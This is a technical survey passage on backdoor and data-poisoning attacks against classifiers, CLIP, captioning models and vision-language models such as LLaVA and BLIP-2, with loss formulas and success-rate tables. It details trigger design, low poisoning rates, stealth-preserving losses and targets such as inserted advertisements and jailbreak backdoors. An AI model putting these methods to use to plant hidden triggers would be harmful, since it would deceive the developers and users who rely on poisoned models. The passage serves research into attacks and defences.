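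Marksman is a training-level attack, which two later papers treat as a limitation. Hou and colleagues say it does not transfer well between architectures. *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2025) states that an attacker who can only poison data cannot use Marksman, because it requires control of the entire training process.

Doan and colleagues' own results suggest that the attacker needs to control only the training of their own classifier, not the victim's. They trained the generator with one classifier, froze it, used it to poison a dataset, and trained new classifiers on that dataset from scratch. The ASR was at least 99.1% on CIFAR-10 and 99.5% on German traffic signs, even when the new classifier had a different architecture. They tried this only on these two datasets, so it is less clear whether it also works with hundreds of classes.

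They suspect that the generator transfers because it learns something close to adversarial examples, which often work on more than one model. If so, some of Marksman's triggers might fool an unpoisoned classifier, and part of its ASR would not come from the backdoor. *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* deliberately uses adversarial perturbations as triggers. Its attack starts with a classifier trained on clean data, computes perturbations that push images towards each target, and adds them to the poisoned data. The paper reports that such perturbations have a low success rate without poisoning and a much higher one with it, so the backdoor does contribute to this attack's success.

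Attacks that rely on data alone have since reached many more labels. Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, report control of classifiers with up to 6,000 classes after poisoning only 0.15% of the training data. They found that learning a trigger for one class makes a network more vulnerable to triggers for other classes, so they designed triggers with shared features, which let the poisoned images for one target help the others too. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IU*, use a network that models the relations between classes to make such triggers hard to see, and report an ASR of up to 91.3% on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet at poisoning rates as low as 0.16%. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images for these classes, so 0.16% is roughly 2,000 images, or two for each target, compared with the 50 at which PatchMT failed.

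### Asking for a class in words

With Marksman, the attacker enters the number of the class they want. Chow and colleagues' Imperio lets them describe it instead. A language model, Llama 2 in the main experiments, turns the instruction $u$ into a vector $M(u)$, and a generator $G$ turns this vector into a pattern:

$$T(u,I)=\mathrm{clip}\big[I+\epsilon\tanh G(M(u))\big].$$

The tanh function keeps every value between −1 and 1, so no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$, and clipping keeps the result within the valid range of pixel values. Unlike Marksman's generator, this one does not take the image as input, so the same instruction always gives the same pattern, which the attacker can save and reuse.

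The generator and classifier again train together, this time on a single loss with a clean part and a backdoor part. For each poisoned example, the training program picks a target label at random and then one of several descriptions of it, such as "jet" or "aircraft" for "airplane". The language model produces rather different vectors for these synonyms, so a classifier trained only on the official label names might respond only to those exact words. Using several descriptions trains the generator to produce similar patterns for similar instructions, and the classifier to treat those patterns alike.

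With instructions used in training, the ASR was at least 99.8% on all three datasets. Chow and colleagues then had GPT-4 write ten new descriptions for each class. With these, the ASR was 98.6% on CIFAR-10 and 83.8% on TinyImageNet, where the attack succeeded much less often for some target classes than for others. The ASR for new descriptions also depended heavily on the language model. With BERT, an older and much smaller model, it was only 41.8% on TinyImageNet, although the ASR for descriptions used in training was still 99.8%.

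The instruction can also be vague. Given an instruction to classify a school bus as anything but a vehicle, Imperio produced a pattern that made the classifier return "cauliflower". This works because the language model's prompt lists the classifier's classes.

Like Marksman, Imperio assumes that the attacker controls training, but Chow and colleagues also used an already trained generator to poison data for new classifiers. When they poisoned 5% of the training images and used a different architecture, the ASR on TinyImageNet was 92.8% for familiar instructions and 69.3% for new ones. Poisoning 20% raised these rates to 99.1% and 79.4%.

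### Where control over a classifier ends

Chow and colleagues describe Imperio as giving the attacker arbitrary control over the victim's output. For a classifier, this means any of its existing labels, since no trigger can add a new one. The backdoor loss is also limited to existing labels, because it measures the probability of the target label. An attacker who wants "submarine" from a CIFAR-10 classifier can get "ship" at best.

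An instruction of any length can only make a TinyImageNet classifier choose one of 200 labels, which is $\log_2 200\approx 7.6$ bits of information. Chow and colleagues' pilot experiment illustrates this with a simpler system, which uses a text classifier to identify the attacker's intended label from the instruction and then adds a ready-made trigger for that label. This system could reach nearly every target, but its accuracy on clean images was only 43.0%, compared with 55.7% for a network without a backdoor. Imperio gives the attacker no outputs that the simpler system could not produce, but it reduces accuracy less and, in their tests, better survives attempts to remove the backdoor.

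### Three claims in one assumption

The fixed-target assumption combines claims that an attack can keep or drop separately. Let $b(\tau,y)$ be the target that the attacker gets by adding trigger $\tau$ to an image of class $y$. The assumption then says:

- *Closed list:* the attacker settles the set of possible targets before training, and every value of $b$ comes from that set.
- *Fixed pairing:* the attacker also settles $b$ itself before training, so that a given trigger on a given class of image has one known target.
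- *Uniform output:* $b$ does not depend on $y$, so every image with the same trigger produces the same output.

| Attack | Closed list | Fixed pairing | Uniform output |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, with one label for all images | yes | yes | yes |
| All-to-all | yes | yes | no |
| One-to-N, colour channels, M-to-N | yes | yes | yes, for each trigger |
| Marksman | yes | partly | yes, for each chosen label |
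| Imperio | yes | partly | yes, for each instruction |

An all-to-all attack sends different classes to different targets, but the pairing is fixed because the attacker writes the rule $b(\tau,y)=y+1$ into the poisoned data. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) raises the success rate of such attacks by choosing more carefully which classes lead to which targets, but the attacker still makes this choice in advance.

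*BadNets* includes an attack that makes the classifier label one digit as another. This attack only partly fits the table because it sets a target for only one class of image, but all three claims hold within that class.

*A Multitarget Backdooring Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2022) departs further from the assumption by tying a single trigger pattern to several preset targets instead of one. The original image determines which target the model outputs. This makes the output harder for a defender to predict, but it also gives the attacker less control, since they cannot choose the target for a particular image.

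All three claims hold for N-to-N attacks if each trigger is considered separately. Attackers can choose a target after training in both N-to-N attacks and Marksman, but in N-to-N attacks they know before training which trigger will produce which target. With colour channels, for example, they know that hidden data in the red channel will mean "cat". Marksman's attackers know beforehand only that a request for "cat" should produce "cat", because the patterns that do this develop during training. The pattern for a new photograph does not exist until the attacker feeds that photograph to the generator.

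Imperio loosens the pairing between triggers and targets in a different way, by generating each trigger pattern from an instruction. An instruction used in training gives a pattern that the attacker could have stored when training ended, much like a trigger in an N-to-N attack. A new instruction gives a new pattern for which nobody specified a target, and on TinyImageNet it led to the intended class about five times out of six. With a vague instruction such as "anything but vehicles", the attacker has not chosen a particular class. In every case, the classifier still outputs one of the labels fixed before training.

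One-to-one and N-to-N attacks assume a fixed target. Marksman and Imperio do so only partly, because they keep the closed list of classes but loosen the pairing between triggers and targets. *MTAttack* applies N-to-N pairings to vision-language models. Lin, Jin and colleagues' any-to-any attack gives up the closed list as well, which is possible only because the model it attacks generates captions.

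## The first attacks on models that join images and text

In 2021, researchers began to attack models that handle both images and text. Some of these models, such as CLIP, only measured how well an image matched a piece of text. Others wrote captions or answered questions, usually with a convolutional network or an object detector for the image and a recurrent network for the words. Today's VLMs have features of both. LLaVA, for example, processes images with CLIP's vision encoder and writes one token at a time, as the older captioning systems did.

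### How a poisoned pair moves an image

CLIP has an image encoder $v$ and a text encoder $w$, which OpenAI trained together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Both produce vectors in the same space, and training brings the vectors of matching pairs together. For a batch of $N$ pairs $(I_i,t_i)$, the loss is

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_{ii},\qquad p_{ij}=\frac{\exp\left[\mathrm{sim}(v(I_i),w(t_j))/\kappa\right]}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp\left[\mathrm{sim}(v(I_i),w(t_k))/\kappa\right]},$$

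where sim is the cosine similarity of two vectors and $\kappa$ is a scaling factor. This is a classifier's loss with the batch's $N$ captions as the labels: $p_{ij}$ is the probability that caption $j$ belongs to image $i$. CLIP adds a second sum in which each caption has to find its image.

If one ignores the fixed length of the vectors, the first sum falls fastest when $v(I_i)$ moves in the direction

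$$w(t_i)-\sum_{j=1}^{N}p_{ij}\,w(t_j),$$

which is towards its own caption and away from the captions that the model currently confuses with it. Now suppose that an attacker pairs a photograph of a dog, with the trigger added, with a caption about basketball. Training pulls the photograph's vector towards basketball. Other poisoned pairs do the same to photographs of cars and kitchens, and the trigger is the only thing that all these photographs share. The encoder can lower the loss on all of them at once by moving any image with the trigger towards captions about basketball.

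The attack takes effect when someone uses CLIP as a *zero-shot* classifier, which needs no labelled training images. The user writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and the classifier picks the text whose vector is closest to the image's. If the image contains the trigger, the closest text is "a photo of a basketball".

### Three hundred pairs in three million

Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, tested a backdoor attack on an open version of CLIP with its standard training settings. They changed only the training data, which came from Conceptual Captions, a dataset of three million captioned images from the web. Their trigger was a checkerboard patch that covered about half a percent of the image, and for the false captions they used real captions from the dataset that mention the target class.

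With 300 poisoned pairs, or 0.01% of the dataset, the ASR for zero-shot classification was about 50%, and accuracy on clean images did not fall significantly. With 1,500 pairs, the ASR was still below 80%. Carlini and Terzis also tested an attack that needs no trigger and is therefore not a backdoor. It made models misclassify one image chosen in advance, and succeeded 40% of the time with three poisoned pairs.

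They compare their poisoning rate of 0.01% with a rate of about 1% in earlier attacks on classifiers. However, those were clean-label attacks, which are harder. The relabelling attack on CIFAR-10 needed a higher rate than theirs, 0.15%, but fewer images, only 75.

The number of poisoned pairs may matter more than their share of the dataset. When Carlini and Terzis varied the dataset from 50,000 to three million pairs, 300 poisoned pairs worked about equally well at every size, while 75 worked less well once the dataset exceeded a million. To save computing time, they measured success by the similarity between the model's embeddings of two triggered images. With 0.01% of the data poisoned, the average similarity was 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for ordinary images. The weight $M/N$ of the 300 poisoned pairs in the loss fell sixty-fold as the dataset grew, with little effect on the backdoor.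 One likely reason is that the clean pairs do not contain the trigger, so adding more of them does not train the model to ignore it.

An attack on a contrastive model also has a difficulty that *BadNets* did not have. A classifier's labels are fixed, but CLIP can reduce the loss on a poisoned pair by moving the caption's vector towards the image's, in which case the image encoder would learn nothing about the trigger. Carlini and Terzis therefore used many different captions for the target class, because changing all their vectors is harder than changing how the model encodes one patch.

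### Altering a finished encoder

Poisoning the pretraining data can't affect an encoder that has already been trained. In *BadEncoder*, Jia, Liu and Gong (2021) considered an attacker who takes a clean encoder, fine-tunes it and publishes the result. A user then downloads it and builds a classifier on top, using clean data and code the attacker hasn't tampered with. In the terms used here, this is a training-level attack on the encoder, even though the attacker doesn't influence how the user trains the classifier.

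The attacker chooses the target with a reference image $R$, for example a photograph of a truck from the web. With $v$ for the clean encoder and $v'$ for the altered one, the loss is

$$-\,\overline{\mathrm{sim}\big(v'(T(I)),v'(R)\big)}\;-\;\lambda_1\,\mathrm{sim}\big(v'(R),v(R)\big)\;-\;\lambda_2\,\overline{\mathrm{sim}\big(v'(I),v(I)\big)},$$

where the bars mean averages over a set of unlabelled images. The first term draws triggered images towards the truck. The second keeps the truck where the clean encoder put it, so that classifiers still recognise it, and the third does the same for ordinary images.

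Jia and colleagues tested the attack on STL10, a set of photographs in ten classes, leaving out one term at a time. The ASR was 99.7% with all three terms, 9.5% without the first and 59.2% without the second. The third term is meant to keep the attack hidden. Without it, the ASR was 9.1%, and accuracy on clean images fell from 76.2% to 50.1%. The attack failed in this case because the damaged classifier no longer recognised the reference truck.

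This loss contains no class name, so the attacker depends on the user's classifier to give the reference image the intended label. Three photographs of trucks, each used alone as the reference image, gave attack success rates of 99.7%, 11.6% and 0.2%. The last two rates were low because the classifier misclassified those trucks. Using all three photographs together gave a rate of 99.2%.

Jia and colleagues then altered OpenAI's own CLIP encoder and used it for zero-shot classification:

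| Test images and target | Accuracy on clean images, clean CLIP | Triggered images given the target label, clean CLIP | ASR, altered CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL10, "truck" | 94.6% | 10.1% | 99.96% |
| German traffic signs, "stop sign" | 29.8% | 2.0% | 99.8% |
| House numbers, "digit zero" | 11.7% | 53.6% | 100.0% |

The result for STL10 is the most informative. The 10.1% for trucks is about what is expected with ten equal classes, since this ASR includes images that really show trucks. Clean CLIP could hardly read house numbers and already labelled more than half of the triggered ones as zeros, so the backdoor explains much less of the 100% in the last row.

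The default attack has one target, but Jia and colleagues also attacked an encoder trained only on images, using three triggers that each had a different target class. Each trigger had an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 99.7%. This is an N-to-N attack, and the attacker still chose the target for each trigger before altering the encoder.

A backdoored vision encoder can also affect a VLM that uses it. LLaVA keeps its vision encoder frozen, so training the rest of the model would not remove a backdoor from the encoder. BadVision, a later attack, plants backdoors in the vision encoders of VLMs.

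### Two attacks named BadCLIP

*CleanCLIP* (2023) weakened backdoors in CLIP by fine-tuning on clean image-text pairs, and tested this method on models trained with 1,500 poisoned pairs from Conceptual Captions. Two 2024 attacks, both called BadCLIP, addressed different shortcomings of the earlier work.

Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) designed the *BadCLIP* backdoor to survive such fine-tuning. A checkerboard patch has nothing to do with bananas, so linking the two requires a noticeable change to the model, and training on clean pairs that show real bananas can then undo the link. They instead computed a patch that, in the clean model, already moves images towards the text "banana" and the vectors of real banana photographs. The poisoned training then needs to change the model less, and later training on real bananas conflicts less with what the model has learned. They report that this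 raised the ASR by 45.3% over earlier attacks when the defender fine-tuned the model.

Liang and colleagues write that the ideal patch would fool the unaltered model, so the attacker would not need to plant a backdoor. Such a patch would be an adversarial example rather than a backdoor trigger.

Bai, Gao and colleagues, in *BadCLIP* (2024), leave both encoders unchanged and attack *prompt learning*. This is a cheap way to adapt CLIP, in which training replaces the words "a photo of a" with a few learned vectors. In their attack, a small network $h$ computes these vectors from the image itself. The score for a class $c$ is then

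$$\mathrm{sim}\big(v(I),\,w(h(I),c)\big),$$

so a trigger changes the text's vector as well as the image's. The attacker trains $h$ together with a faint noise pattern that serves as the trigger. The victim is a customer who buys prompt learning as a service.

Across 11 datasets, the average ASR was 99.5% for classes the attacker had used in training and 99.0% for other classes from the same datasets. When Bai and colleagues used learned vectors that did not depend on the image, the ASR was still 95.3% for the training classes but only 2.2% for the new ones. This backdoor therefore depends on the change in the text's vector to work on new classes. Accuracy on clean images of the training classes was 79.6%, slightly below the 80.5% of a similar method without a backdoor.

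Bai and colleagues also report that BadEncoder needs a lot of extra data. On STL10, its ASR fell from almost 100% with 50,000 extra images to 17.4% with 1,000, and to 11.5% with 5,000 images of house numbers. Jia and colleagues had found BadEncoder less sensitive to the choice of extra data, with an ASR between 84.8% and 98.2% using 10,000 pictures of food. However, they attacked a smaller encoder and used more images than Bai and colleagues did in their two weakest results.

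### A longer list with the same target

CLIP users supply the list of possible outputs, so they can add "a photo of a submarine" at any time without retraining the model. A CIFAR-10 classifier's outputs are built into the model and don't include "submarine".

Being able to choose the list of classes helps the user more than the attacker, who still has to pick the target before training. The poisoned captions about basketball, the photograph of a truck and the computed banana patch each tie the trigger to one region of the vector space. Triggered images still map to that region even if the user adds a thousand new classes. If the user's list does not include the target, a triggered image is assigned the closest listed class, and the attacker has little control over which class that is.

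Bai and colleagues trained the backdoor on ImageNet and tested it on ten other datasets, including one of food and one of human actions. The attack success rate was 100% on nine of them and 99.8% on the tenth. The attack therefore worked with new lists of classes, but its target was always the same ImageNet class, so the attacker gained no new choice of output.

These attacks keep the fixed-target assumption. Users can now supply any list of classes, but the attacker still has a closed list of targets, and each trigger is tied to its target as firmly as in *BadNets*. Later attacks on CLIP have mostly changed other things. *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) uses a concept already in the image as the trigger instead of adding one, but the target is still a predefined label. *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) tests its defence against attacks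 with "umbrella" as the only target. The 2021 methods are now baselines. *BadCLIP++* (2026) reports a nearly perfect ASR with 0.3% of the data poisoned, across five model architectures and 19 defences.

### One trigger in the image and one in the question

CLIP can rank existing texts but cannot write new ones. Visual question answering models were closer to today's VLMs because they took an image and a question and returned an answer. Many systems of the time chose the answer from a list of common ones, so they were classifiers with two inputs.

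In *Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering* (2021), Walmer and colleagues put one trigger in the image and another in the question. The backdoor is designed to change the model's answer only when both triggers are present. As in Xue and colleagues' N-to-One attack, the extra trigger guards against accidental activation but doesn't add another target.

These systems often took their image features from a pretrained network that stayed fixed during training. If that network discarded most of the image trigger, the rest of the model could not learn to detect it. The attacker could not retrain the network, so Walmer and colleagues optimised the trigger until it showed clearly in the network's features.

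Walmer and colleagues released TrojVQA, a collection of 840 clean and backdoored question-answering models, to help others develop defences. The study took more than 4,000 GPU-hours. They call it the first study of backdoors in multimodal models, but Carlini and Terzis had published their attack on CLIP-style models six months earlier. It is safer to credit Walmer's group with the first backdoor that requires a trigger in each kind of input.

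### A captioning model with one sentence to add

Captioning models generate text instead of choosing from a list of answers. *Object-Oriented Backdoor Attack against Image Captioning* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) presented what it describes as the first backdoor attack on such a model. The attack targeted Show-Attend-and-Tell, in which a convolutional network processes the image and a recurrent network writes the caption, using attention to focus on different parts of the image for different words.

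Captions mostly describe objects, so Li, Zhong and colleagues put the trigger on the objects in a picture. An object detector finds objects such as people, handbags and umbrellas, and the attacker adds faint random noise to each of these regions. The trigger therefore looks different in every picture. The attacker uses the detector as a separate tool, outside the captioning model, so this is a data-level attack.

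The target was less varied. Every poisoned picture received the caption "you are under attack". For comparison, Li, Zhong and colleagues also used a white patch in the style of *BadNets*. Flickr8k and Flickr30k are collections of about 8,000 and 31,000 photographs with five captions each:

| Dataset | Trigger | ASR | Clean images given the target sentence | BLEU-4 on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
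| Flickr8k | none | – | – | 59.1 |
| Flickr8k | white patch | 90.8% | 2.4% | 56.4 |
| Flickr8k | noise on objects | 94.6% | 4.9% | 56.7 |
| Flickr30k | none | – | – | 64.4 |
| Flickr30k | white patch | 96.0% | 1.6% | 62.2 |
| Flickr30k | noise on objects | 97.6% | 2.4% | 63.2 |

BLEU-4 measures how many sequences of up to four words a caption shares with human-written captions. It fell by 2.4 points on Flickr8k and 1.2 on Flickr30k. Li, Zhong and colleagues say that caption quality fell by less than 1%, but this holds only for some versions of the score.

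The attack was also easier to discover than the paper suggests. On Flickr8k, about one clean picture in 20 received the caption "you are under attack", which an owner would notice after trying a few dozen photographs. The noise set off the backdoor by accident more often than the white patch did, probably because faint noise is harder to distinguish from the normal texture of a photograph. The attacker poisoned 30% of the training pictures, or 1,800 on Flickr8k, and replaced all their captions with the same sentence. Anyone who sorted the captions alphabetically would find them.

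When the target output is a fixed sentence, only its opening has to depend on the trigger. Ordinary captions hardly ever start with "you are under", so in practice the backdoor only has to determine whether the first word begins a description of the picture or the slogan. This is a two-way classification, even though the model could generate any sentence its vocabulary allows.

Kwon and Lee published a similar attack a few months later, in *Toward Backdoor Attacks for Image Captioning Model in Deep Neural Networks* (2022). They used MS-COCO, a larger collection of captioned photographs, and another captioning model with a recurrent network. With a trigger size of 4%, the average ASR was 96.7%, and the error rate on clean pictures was 9.7%. They still describe the result in classifier terms, as an image the model misrecognises "as a target class".

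In these attacks the slogan replaces the whole caption. A user who sees "you are under attack" under a photograph of a beach learns nothing about the beach and can tell that something is wrong. Fan and colleagues argue in *Stealthy Targeted Backdoor Attacks against Image Captioning* (2024) that people easily spot a sentence or word unrelated to the picture. Lyu, Pang and colleagues (2024) also object, in *TrojVLM*, that the older attacks erase the content of the image. The recurrent captioning models were out of date by then, and TrojVLM attacks BLIP-2, a VLM with a pretrained language model. It inserts the attacker's text while keeping the rest of the caption.

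## What a target can be when the model writes free text

A CIFAR-10 classifier has ten possible outputs. LLaVA's language model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so the number of token strings of length 20, about as long as a detailed one-sentence caption, is

$$32{,}000^{20}\approx 10^{90}.$$

Nearly all of these strings are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, there would be $10^{20}$ captions of this length, far more than an attacker could list. Choosing one of ten labels takes 3.3 bits, while choosing one of the $10^{90}$ strings takes about 299.

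These figures count what the model can write, not what the attacker can choose. An attacker who trains a captioning model to write "you are under attack" has one target string and can't choose another after training, just like the attacker of a classifier with one target label. But free text allows new kinds of target. The attacker can fix part of an answer and let the model write the rest, or fix a rule for changing the answer.

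### One photograph, five targets

*BackdoorVLM* sorts the targets of attacks on VLMs into five categories. Suppose that the correct caption for a photograph is "a brown dog runs along a beach". With the trigger in the image or the prompt, the result could be:

| Category | Output with the trigger | What the attacker fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted refusal | "Sorry, I can't help with that." | the whole answer |
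| Malicious injection | "A brown dog runs along a beach. Visit the Harbour Café." | an added phrase |
| Jailbreak | the same caption, but relaxed safety behaviour on other requests | a way of behaving |
| Concept substitution | "A brown cat runs along a beach." | a pair of concepts |
| Perceptual hijack | "A bowl of oranges stands on a table." | a different image |

In the benchmark's tests, concept substitution replaces "car" with "banana", and perceptual hijack makes the model treat every triggered image as the *Mona Lisa*.

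A targeted refusal is the closest free-text equivalent of a target label. It satisfies all three claims of the fixed-target assumption because the attacker chooses the refusal sentence and its trigger before training, and every triggered image gets the same output.

Malicious injection adds the same phrase to every triggered caption, while the rest of the caption should still describe the photograph. Two triggered images therefore get different captions containing the same advertisement. Concept substitution resembles the class-to-class attack in *BadNets*, since the attacker fixes a rule that applies to images of one kind, but the substituted word, such as "cat", has to fit into a sentence the model is writing about a particular photograph.

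In a perceptual hijack, the attacker chooses what the model appears to see but leaves the wording of its answer open. To make the training answers, *BackdoorVLM* showed a clean LLaVA the *Mona Lisa* with questions about other pictures and told it to point out any mismatch. A user who asks about a dog in a triggered image may therefore be told that the picture is a portrait of a woman. *BadEncoder* similarly trained CLIP to represent triggered images like a reference photograph of a truck, but the user's classifier could only output a label.

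### How inserted text damages a caption

A refusal is easy to train because it is a fixed sentence, but an inserted phrase is harder because the model has to write the attacker's words and still describe the picture. Lyu and colleagues designed TrojVLM for this problem. Their attacker controls training, adds a small patch to some images, and inserts the target text at a random position in the reference captions. They tried a single word, a sentence and a web address as targets.

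If the target is the word "banana", one altered caption might read "a brown dog banana runs along a beach". Leaving out the image and the prompt, which are also conditions, the loss now contains the terms

$$-\log p(\text{banana}\mid\text{a brown dog})\;-\;\log p(\text{runs}\mid\text{a brown dog banana}).$$

A pretrained language model gives a very low probability to "banana" after "dog" and to "runs" after "banana", so both loss terms are large at first. Training lowers them by making both words more likely in those contexts. In the next example, "banana" appears somewhere else, and training has to make another unnatural pair of adjacent words likely.

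The random position also makes the task harder. This caption has seven words, so "banana" could go in eight places, and nothing in the photograph indicates which one the attacker picked. At best, the model can give "banana" a probability of 1/8 at the start, 1/7 after the first word if it has not yet appeared, and so on up to 1 after the last word. To do this, it has to track whether it has already written the target while also describing the dog. Lyu and colleagues found that models trained only on the next-token loss sometimes repeated the target text or produced nonsense such as "eating a spoon".

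They attribute this to damaged associations between words. However, they train only BLIP-2's projector, which condenses each image into 32 vectors, and leave the language model frozen, so the word associations it learned don't change. The damage must come through the 32 vectors, which now have to encode the attacker's instruction as well as the content of the image.

### The semantic preservation loss

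To limit the damage, TrojVLM adds a second loss. Each token has an embedding, a vector that represents it inside the language model, and tokens with related meanings tend to have similar embeddings. Let $e_t$ be the embedding of the token at position $t$ of the reference caption, and $\hat e_t$ the embedding that the model predicts there. For a caption of $n$ tokens, the semantic preservation loss is

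$$\ell_{\text{SP}}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\cos(\hat e_t,e_t),$$

where the cosine is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The attacker averages this over the clean and the poisoned examples separately, then adds both averages to the ordinary loss.

The next-token loss depends only on the probability of the exact reference token. If that token is "dog" and the model gives it a probability of 0.3, the loss is the same whether the other 0.7 goes to "puppy" or to "spoon". The semantic preservation loss can differ between these cases. If the cosine with "dog" were 0.8 for "puppy" and 0.1 for "spoon", their losses would be −0.8 and −0.1, so training would discourage "spoon" more strongly.

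The name slightly overstates what the loss measures. The loss compares tokens one position at a time, so it doesn't measure the meaning of the whole sentence or how well the sentence fits the image. For a poisoned example, the reference caption also includes the attacker's text, so minimizing the loss also trains the model to write the target.

Lyu and colleagues tested the attack on Flickr8k with a sentence as the target. They measured caption quality with CIDEr, which compares a caption with several human ones and gives more weight to distinctive phrases, after removing the target text from the output. A clean BLIP-2 scored 113.5 on clean images. On triggered images, the results were:

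| Attack | CIDEr | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| TrojVLM | 114.3 | 97.9% |
| TrojVLM without the semantic preservation loss | 108.4 | 97.9% |
| Patch in the style of *BadNets* | 101.5 | 98.0% |
| Blended image | 4.5 | 100% |

The blended image had the best ASR, 100%, but its CIDEr was only 4.5, which means that the rest of the caption had almost nothing to do with the photograph. With TrojVLM, the rest of the caption was as good as a clean model's.

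Removing the extra loss lowered CIDEr by 5.9 points and left the ASR unchanged. With the other two kinds of target text, removing it lowered CIDEr by 3.6 and 2.3 points and the ASR by one to two percentage points. The loss therefore helps modestly. For comparison, moving the patch to another part of the image changed TrojVLM's CIDEr by up to four points, and even without the extra loss the captions were far better than those of the blended attack.

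Another test by Lyu and colleagues suggests how the model can write the target text and still describe the image. They kept only the 1% of image tokens that contained the patch and set the others to zero. The model still wrote the target sentence, followed by a description of a man in a white shirt and black trousers. When they set every image token to zero, it wrote only the description of the man. The target text therefore depended only on the patch, and the model added a generic caption when it had no picture to describe.

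### An attacker without the training data

TrojVLM assumes an attacker who has the victim's training data. Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-of-Distribution Data*. In their attack, VLOOD, the attacker has a finished model but not the data used to fine-tune it, and uses public data instead. They take 3,000 clean image-text pairs from a different dataset, add altered copies of them, and train the projector on the mixture. For example, they use pairs from COCO to attack a model fine-tuned on Flickr8k.

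This is still a training-level attack, since the attacker chooses the loss:

$$(1-\lambda)\,(\ell_c+\ell_{\text{keep}})+\lambda\,(\ell_b+\ell_{\text{emb}}).$$

Here $\ell_c$ and $\ell_b$ are the next-token losses on clean and triggered examples. The term $\ell_{\text{keep}}$ grows as the backdoored model's next-token probabilities on clean images diverge from the original model's. The term $\ell_{\text{emb}}$ serves a similar purpose to TrojVLM's semantic preservation loss, but it uses the distance between embeddings instead of the angle and applies only to triggered examples. During training, the weight $\lambda$ rises when the model does better on clean examples than on triggered ones, and falls when it does worse.

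On Flickr8k, Lyu and colleagues compared the full attack with simpler versions. The third column below gives the share of clean images whose captions contained the target text:

| Training | CIDEr, clean images | False activations | CIDEr, triggered images | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token loss only | 111.9 | 62.7% | 111.4 | 99.9% |
| With $\ell_{\text{keep}}$ | 114.0 | 0.0% | 111.6 | 0.0% |
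| With changing $\lambda$ | 104.0 | 0.0% | 109.7 | 99.9% |
| VLOOD | 115.0 | 0.0% | 110.7 | 99.9% |

With the ordinary loss, triggered images produced the target and still got good captions, but the backdoor was not hidden because nearly two thirds of clean images also set it off. VLOOD's improvement is therefore on clean images. Its paper stresses consistency on triggered images, but its CIDEr on those is slightly lower than with the ordinary loss.

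Adding only $\ell_{\text{keep}}$ removed both the false activations and the backdoor, because pulling the model back towards the original also undoes what it has learned about the trigger. The changing weight restored the balance between learning the trigger and staying close to the original model.

The contribution of each component is less certain. Lyu and colleagues also tried replacing both added losses with second copies of the ordinary ones. If $\lambda$ still changed during training, this only doubles the loss in the table's third row and should give nearly the same model. Yet false activations went from 0% to 98.5%. When results vary this much between nearly identical set-ups, it is hard to attribute them to any single term.

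The attack was also easier to notice in question answering, provided the owner had a record of the model's original score. On OK-VQA, a set of questions that require outside knowledge, a clean BLIP-2 scored 45.0, while the backdoored one scored 39.4 on clean inputs and had an ASR of 97.7%.

The VLOOD experiments also help to explain why a blended image does so badly on caption quality. Lyu and colleagues compared it with Shadowcast, another attack whose trigger covers the whole picture. On triggered Flickr8k images, the two attacks had identical scores on all four measures of caption quality, and the same happened on a second VLM, MiniGPT-4. This would be very unlikely unless the models wrote the same text for every triggered image. The attacks probably made the models write a fixed caption, like the slogan in the first captioning attacks, instead of inserting a phrase into a normal caption.

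### Triggers in the picture and triggers in the prompt

TrojVLM and VLOOD both assume that the attacker controls training. *BackdoorVLM* instead uses data-level attacks in its main comparison, adding about 200 poisoned examples to 20,000 clean ones, a poisoning rate of roughly 1%. The victim trains the projector and the language model as usual and keeps the vision encoder frozen. The comparison covers two VLMs, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

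The three triggers below are a small patch of noise, a cartoon picture blended faintly into the whole image, and a made-up word in the prompt. The figures are attack success rates, with LLaVA first and Qwen second:

| Target | Patch | Blended image | Word in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.0% / 5.2% | 97.3% / 64.3% | 100% / 99.9% |
| Added phrase | 0.0% / 0.0% | 93.5% / 29.9% | 100% / 100% |
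| Swapped concept | 17.1% / 19.9% | 70.2% / 36.3% | 73.0% / 77.5% |
| Different image | 0.6% / 3.0% | 93.8% / 72.2% | 98.4% / 99.0% |

The trigger word in the prompt worked best in every case. *BackdoorVLM* attributes this to VLMs giving more weight to written instructions than to visual evidence. The frozen encoder may also contribute, because training can directly change how the language model responds to a word, while a patch has to pass through an encoder that never learned to single it out. The blended picture is easier to detect because it covers the whole image, and the model may need to recognise only part of it. It still did much worse on Qwen than on LLaVA, so an image trigger's success on one model is weak evidence that it will work on another.

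The 93.5% success rate for an added phrase on LLaVA doesn't measure whether the rest of the caption was usable. The benchmark measures caption quality on clean images, and counts an injection as successful if the output ends with the exact phrase. A useless caption that ended with the phrase would pass this test, and blended images produced such captions in Lyu and colleagues' experiments.

Swapping a concept was the hardest target for the prompt-word trigger on both models and for the blended-image trigger on LLaVA. On Qwen, the blended image did even worse at adding a phrase. A refusal uses the same words every time, whereas a swap requires the model to recognise a car, write "banana" instead of "car", and leave the rest of the sentence alone. The patch's 17.1% on LLaVA overstates its effect, because the same model made the swap 11.2% of the time without any trigger. The patch added only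 about six points, and some of the apparent backdoor effect was a general confusion between cars and bananas.

The imbalance between words and pictures also affects attacks that use both. Walmer and colleagues designed their dual-key backdoor for question answering so that neither trigger would work alone. In *BackdoorVLM*, a model trained on a patch plus a word gave the target refusal 100% of the time when the input contained both triggers or only the word, and never when it contained only the patch. The word alone was enough to lower the training loss, so the model did not learn to respond to the patch.

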